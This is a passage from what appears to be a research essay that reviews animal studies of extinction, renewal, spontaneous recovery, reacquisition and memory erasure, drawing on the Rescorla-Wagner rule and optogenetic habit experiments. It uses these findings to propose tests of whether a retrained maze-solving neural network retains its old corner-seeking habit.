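A change of chamber would normally have reduced pressing, as it did when the researchers moved half the rats for extinction. Extinction learning therefore depended more on the chamber than the original habit did. In a second experiment, 12 sessions without food reduced overall pressing more than 4 did, but did not detectably weaken renewal.

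A new context doesn't always bring back an extinguished response. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats that had learned to respond to a signal for a reward responded less in a new context than in the one used for both training and extinction.

*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026) examines something closer to a habit of going to one place. Rats faced a row of levers, and only the middle one gave a reward. Their presses spread out during extinction, then briefly clustered around the middle again when the rats returned to the original context. But the rats favoured the middle of the row throughout, so the preference had not disappeared before they returned.

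### Subtraction or a gate

A simple learning rule explains why extinction might leave part of the original learning in place. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, start from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which belongs to the family of associative-learning models that Brown and Young borrowed from. It changes the strength *V* of every cue that is present by

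$$\Delta V_i = \beta\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here *β* is the learning rate, *λ* is 1 if the reward comes and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum is over all the cues present. During extinction, the surroundings acquire a negative strength, which offsets the old cue's strength and keeps it from falling further.

Suppose the lever and the chamber are the only cues, and their strengths change at the same rate. Training in chamber A gives each a strength of 0.5. Extinction in chamber B lowers the lever to 0.25 and gives B a strength of −0.25. The total in B is now zero, so learning stops. Back in A, the total is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and in an unfamiliar chamber it is 0.25. B's negative strength only cancels the lever's remaining strength, as the opposing component does in the two-weight model.

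The rats' behavior didn't fully match this calculation. If extinction takes place in A, the values of the lever and the chamber both fall to zero, so the rule predicts no renewal in B, where Bouton and colleagues found the 67.2% increase. The rule also predicts that time in A without the lever should reduce A's value of 0.5 and so weaken renewal. In another experiment, Bouton and colleagues gave rats four such sessions for every extinction session, and renewal was no weaker.

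Alternatively, the surroundings where extinction took place could act as a gate, signalling that the old relationship doesn't currently hold. Several experiments with signalled rewards and shocks looked for a direct inhibitory effect of these surroundings and didn't find one, which favours the gate explanation. The question remains open for rewarded actions.

### Delays, free rewards and fast relearning

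Extinguished responses can return even if the surroundings stay the same. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Quirk in which different groups of rats waited between 0 and 14 days after a fear response was extinguished. The longer they had waited, the more fear they showed.

Rewarded actions also recover after extinction. Sixteen rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food, but finished training on one of the two more than a week before the other. During extinction, they performed both about equally often. Two days later, both responses had partly returned, and the more recently trained one had returned more strongly. Equal response rates at the end of extinction therefore did not mean that the two responses would recover equally.

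*Extinction and spontaneous recovery of spatial behavior in pigeons* (Leising, Wong and Blaisdell, 2015) describes a useful control for such tests. The experimenter extinguishes two signals in the same animal, then tests one immediately and the other after a delay. A stronger response to the signal tested after the delay indicates recovery.

In a reinstatement test, the experimenter supplies the reward, or a cue for it, without requiring the response. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking* (2026), rats pressed a lever for two food pellets and a four-second light. After six extinction sessions, the researchers showed the light once without requiring a press, and the rats pressed more than on the last day of extinction. However, each press also turned on the light again during this test, so the initial presentation may not have caused the whole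 increase. The next day's test added a pellet at the start but was otherwise the same, so it had the same weakness.

Reacquisition is the animal version of the relearning test. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* describes faster relearning as a consistent finding. In a 1964 experiment by Reynolds, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Accurate and rapid reconditioning of spaced responding*, animals learned to wait 20 seconds between responses. After extinction, two rewards restored the pattern.

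More extinction may slow this return without preventing it. According to *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a 2026 review, when alcohol became available again, rats that had gone through extinction responded less at first than rats that had not, but their total responding was similar. They were also willing to work harder for alcohol than during their first training. That could reflect their longer experience with alcohol as well as a surviving habit.

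Occasional rewards during extinction can make relearning slower. *The effect of gradual extinction training* describes an experiment in which rats first learned that a signal meant food. For the first eight days of extinction, food still followed two of every eight signals. These rats relearned more slowly than rats that had received no food during extinction. The proposed reason is that they no longer took a rewarded trial as a sign that another would follow.

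In the two-weight model, by contrast, episodes that still reward going to the corner preserve the heuristic. The difference depends on memory, because a rat can use the outcome of the last trial as a cue for the next, while the maze network receives only the current image.

### A replaced habit that came back

Ordinary extinction also differs from decorrelating training in that it doesn't reward an alternative. Bouton and colleagues discuss a closer design, in which the experimenter stops rewarding one response and starts rewarding another. When the rewards for the second response also stop, the first often returns, an effect called resurgence. In the maze, resurgence would mean that a retrained mouse heads for the corner once there is no cheese to find.

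*Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation* (Smith, Virkud and colleagues, 2012) directly tested whether an old habit survives after a newer one replaces it. Rats ran through a T-shaped maze in which a tone indicated the correct turn. A correct left turn earned chocolate milk, and a correct right turn earned sugar water (Trafton, *How the brain controls our habits*). After long training, the researchers mixed the milk with a substance that causes nausea. The rats stopped drinking it but kept running left when the tone told them to, which is the usual sign of a habit.

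Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, report making neurons in the infralimbic cortex, a small part of the prefrontal cortex, sensitive to light so they could switch them off during a run of about three seconds. This blocked the habit within three runs on average. The rats made about half as many runs to the milk when instructed to go there, and the change lasted on later days without the light.

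Over the following weeks, the rats formed a new habit of running right even when the tone indicated left, although these runs earned nothing. When the researchers switched off the same neurons again, the new habit stopped and the first returned, within two runs on average. The rats ran left at the tone and even drank the milk. Over further sessions, which continued for up to 20 days, they went back almost entirely to their original behaviour. Control rats kept the new habit.

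Switching off the neurons before the second habit had formed did not bring back the first, so the intervention doesn't simply cause left turns. The rats still avoided the milk in their home cages, so they hadn't lost their dislike of it. "This habit was never really forgotten," Smith told Trafton. Two runs would have been very little time to relearn it.

The result fits a heuristic that was outweighed, since the old habit takes over once the new one is disabled, but it also fits one that was gated. In *Breaking habits with a flash of light* (Yong, 2012), Smith suggests that habits are stacked and that the infralimbic cortex promotes the newest. Bernard Balleine, who did not co-author the study, points out in the same article that this region has no direct connection to others involved in habits, so it is hard to say why switching it off works.

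*Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (Barker, Glen and colleagues, 2018) independently supports the first part of the experiment. Switching off the region in mice as they made a habitual press made them sensitive again to whether pressing affected the reward. The 2018 study did not test whether an older habit could return.

The rat study has a serious limitation as a comparison with decorrelating training because the researchers never moved the reward. Turning left at the left tone still led to milk, and turning right at the right tone still led to sugar water, which the rats wanted. The rats therefore kept practising the right-turn half of the original rule, while the left-turn half lost its appeal but stayed correct. A closer experiment would make the tones uninformative, retrain the rats and then switch off the same neurons.

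Smith and Graybiel describe recordings that Barnes and colleagues made during actual extinction in another, deeper brain region, the striatum, which is involved in habits. As rats learned a maze, activity there became concentrated at the beginning and end of each run. Activity went back to roughly the untrained pattern when the researchers removed or greatly reduced the rewards, but the learned pattern returned almost fully formed once the rewards were restored. Smith and Graybiel leave open whether the learned pattern was suppressed during extinction, moved elsewhere or became too faint to detect.

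### Can extinction erase the original learning?

Extinction may still weaken what the animal first learned. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that extinguished fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction causes synaptic changes that resemble a weakening of the original connections. Partial return is weaker evidence on its own, because the test may not remove all of the suppression.

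A stronger claim for erasure began with a 2009 fear experiment by Monfils and colleagues. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* explains that they trained rats to fear a sound, played it briefly a day later as a reminder, and began extinction shortly afterwards. The reminder was supposed to make the stored memory temporarily changeable, so that extinction would rewrite it instead of adding a competing memory. The fear did not return after a delay, in a new context or after another shock.

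Later experiments often failed to reproduce this:

| Work | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012) | People, two experiments | Fear returned with or without a reminder |
| *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* (2016) | Rats | No sign of extinction 3.25 hours after the procedure |
| *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* (2017) | Fear conditioning followed by reinstatement | Less fear with a reminder than without |
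| *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* (2020) | People in virtual reality | Similar recovery with and without a reminder |

*The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) lists four failed attempts and discusses whether differences in procedure explain them. In one, mice received the reminder 29 days after training, and extinction worked no better than usual. However, *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reminder ten minutes before extinction reduced later fear, and the difference persisted in tests up to 90 days later. Two other experiments found the same benefit over shorter periods.

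Results with rewards are also mixed. In *Updating appetitive memory during reconsolidation window*, a reminder made no overall difference to whether rats turned toward a signal for food after extinction. *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* reports that in earlier work with alcohol and morphine, reminders of drug cues sped up relearning, which is hard to reconcile with erasure. In its own cocaine experiment, reminding rats of the drug itself an hour before extinction slowed relearning.

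Even the successful experiments mostly show that a response failed to return in particular tests. Stronger or less context-dependent suppression could also prevent its return, so these experiments establish more durable extinction, not erasure.

### Tests for a retrained mouse

Renewal is the easiest of the four tests to use on an artificial agent. Researchers could train the maze agent on one background with the cheese in the corner, then retrain it on another background with the cheese in random places. They would then freeze its weights and test it on both backgrounds and a new one. If the corner habit returned on the first background, that would be good evidence of a gate. An unfamiliar background might also make the cheese harder to detect, so they would need a control agent that saw the same backgrounds but always had cheese in random places.

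To test for reacquisition, the researchers would run the relearning test with a few rewarded corner visits and the same control. Reinstatement has no straightforward equivalent because the maze network doesn't receive the reward as an input. An unearned reward can affect the network only through further training, which would strengthen whatever moves came just before the reward.

Spontaneous recovery is impossible in a memoryless network with frozen weights, because the same image always produces the same action probabilities, no matter how much time has passed. Paskewitz and colleagues had to make inhibition decay over time to reproduce spontaneous recovery in their model. An agent that kept learning could show something similar if later training weakened the correction faster than the heuristic.

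These experiments suggest tests for the maze network, but they are not evidence about gradient descent. A rat's brain may keep old habits through mechanisms that the network lacks, and the rats were trained under very different conditions. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does match gradient descent on squared error in a linear model, but its implications for such a model follow from the mathematics, whether or not rats behave that way.
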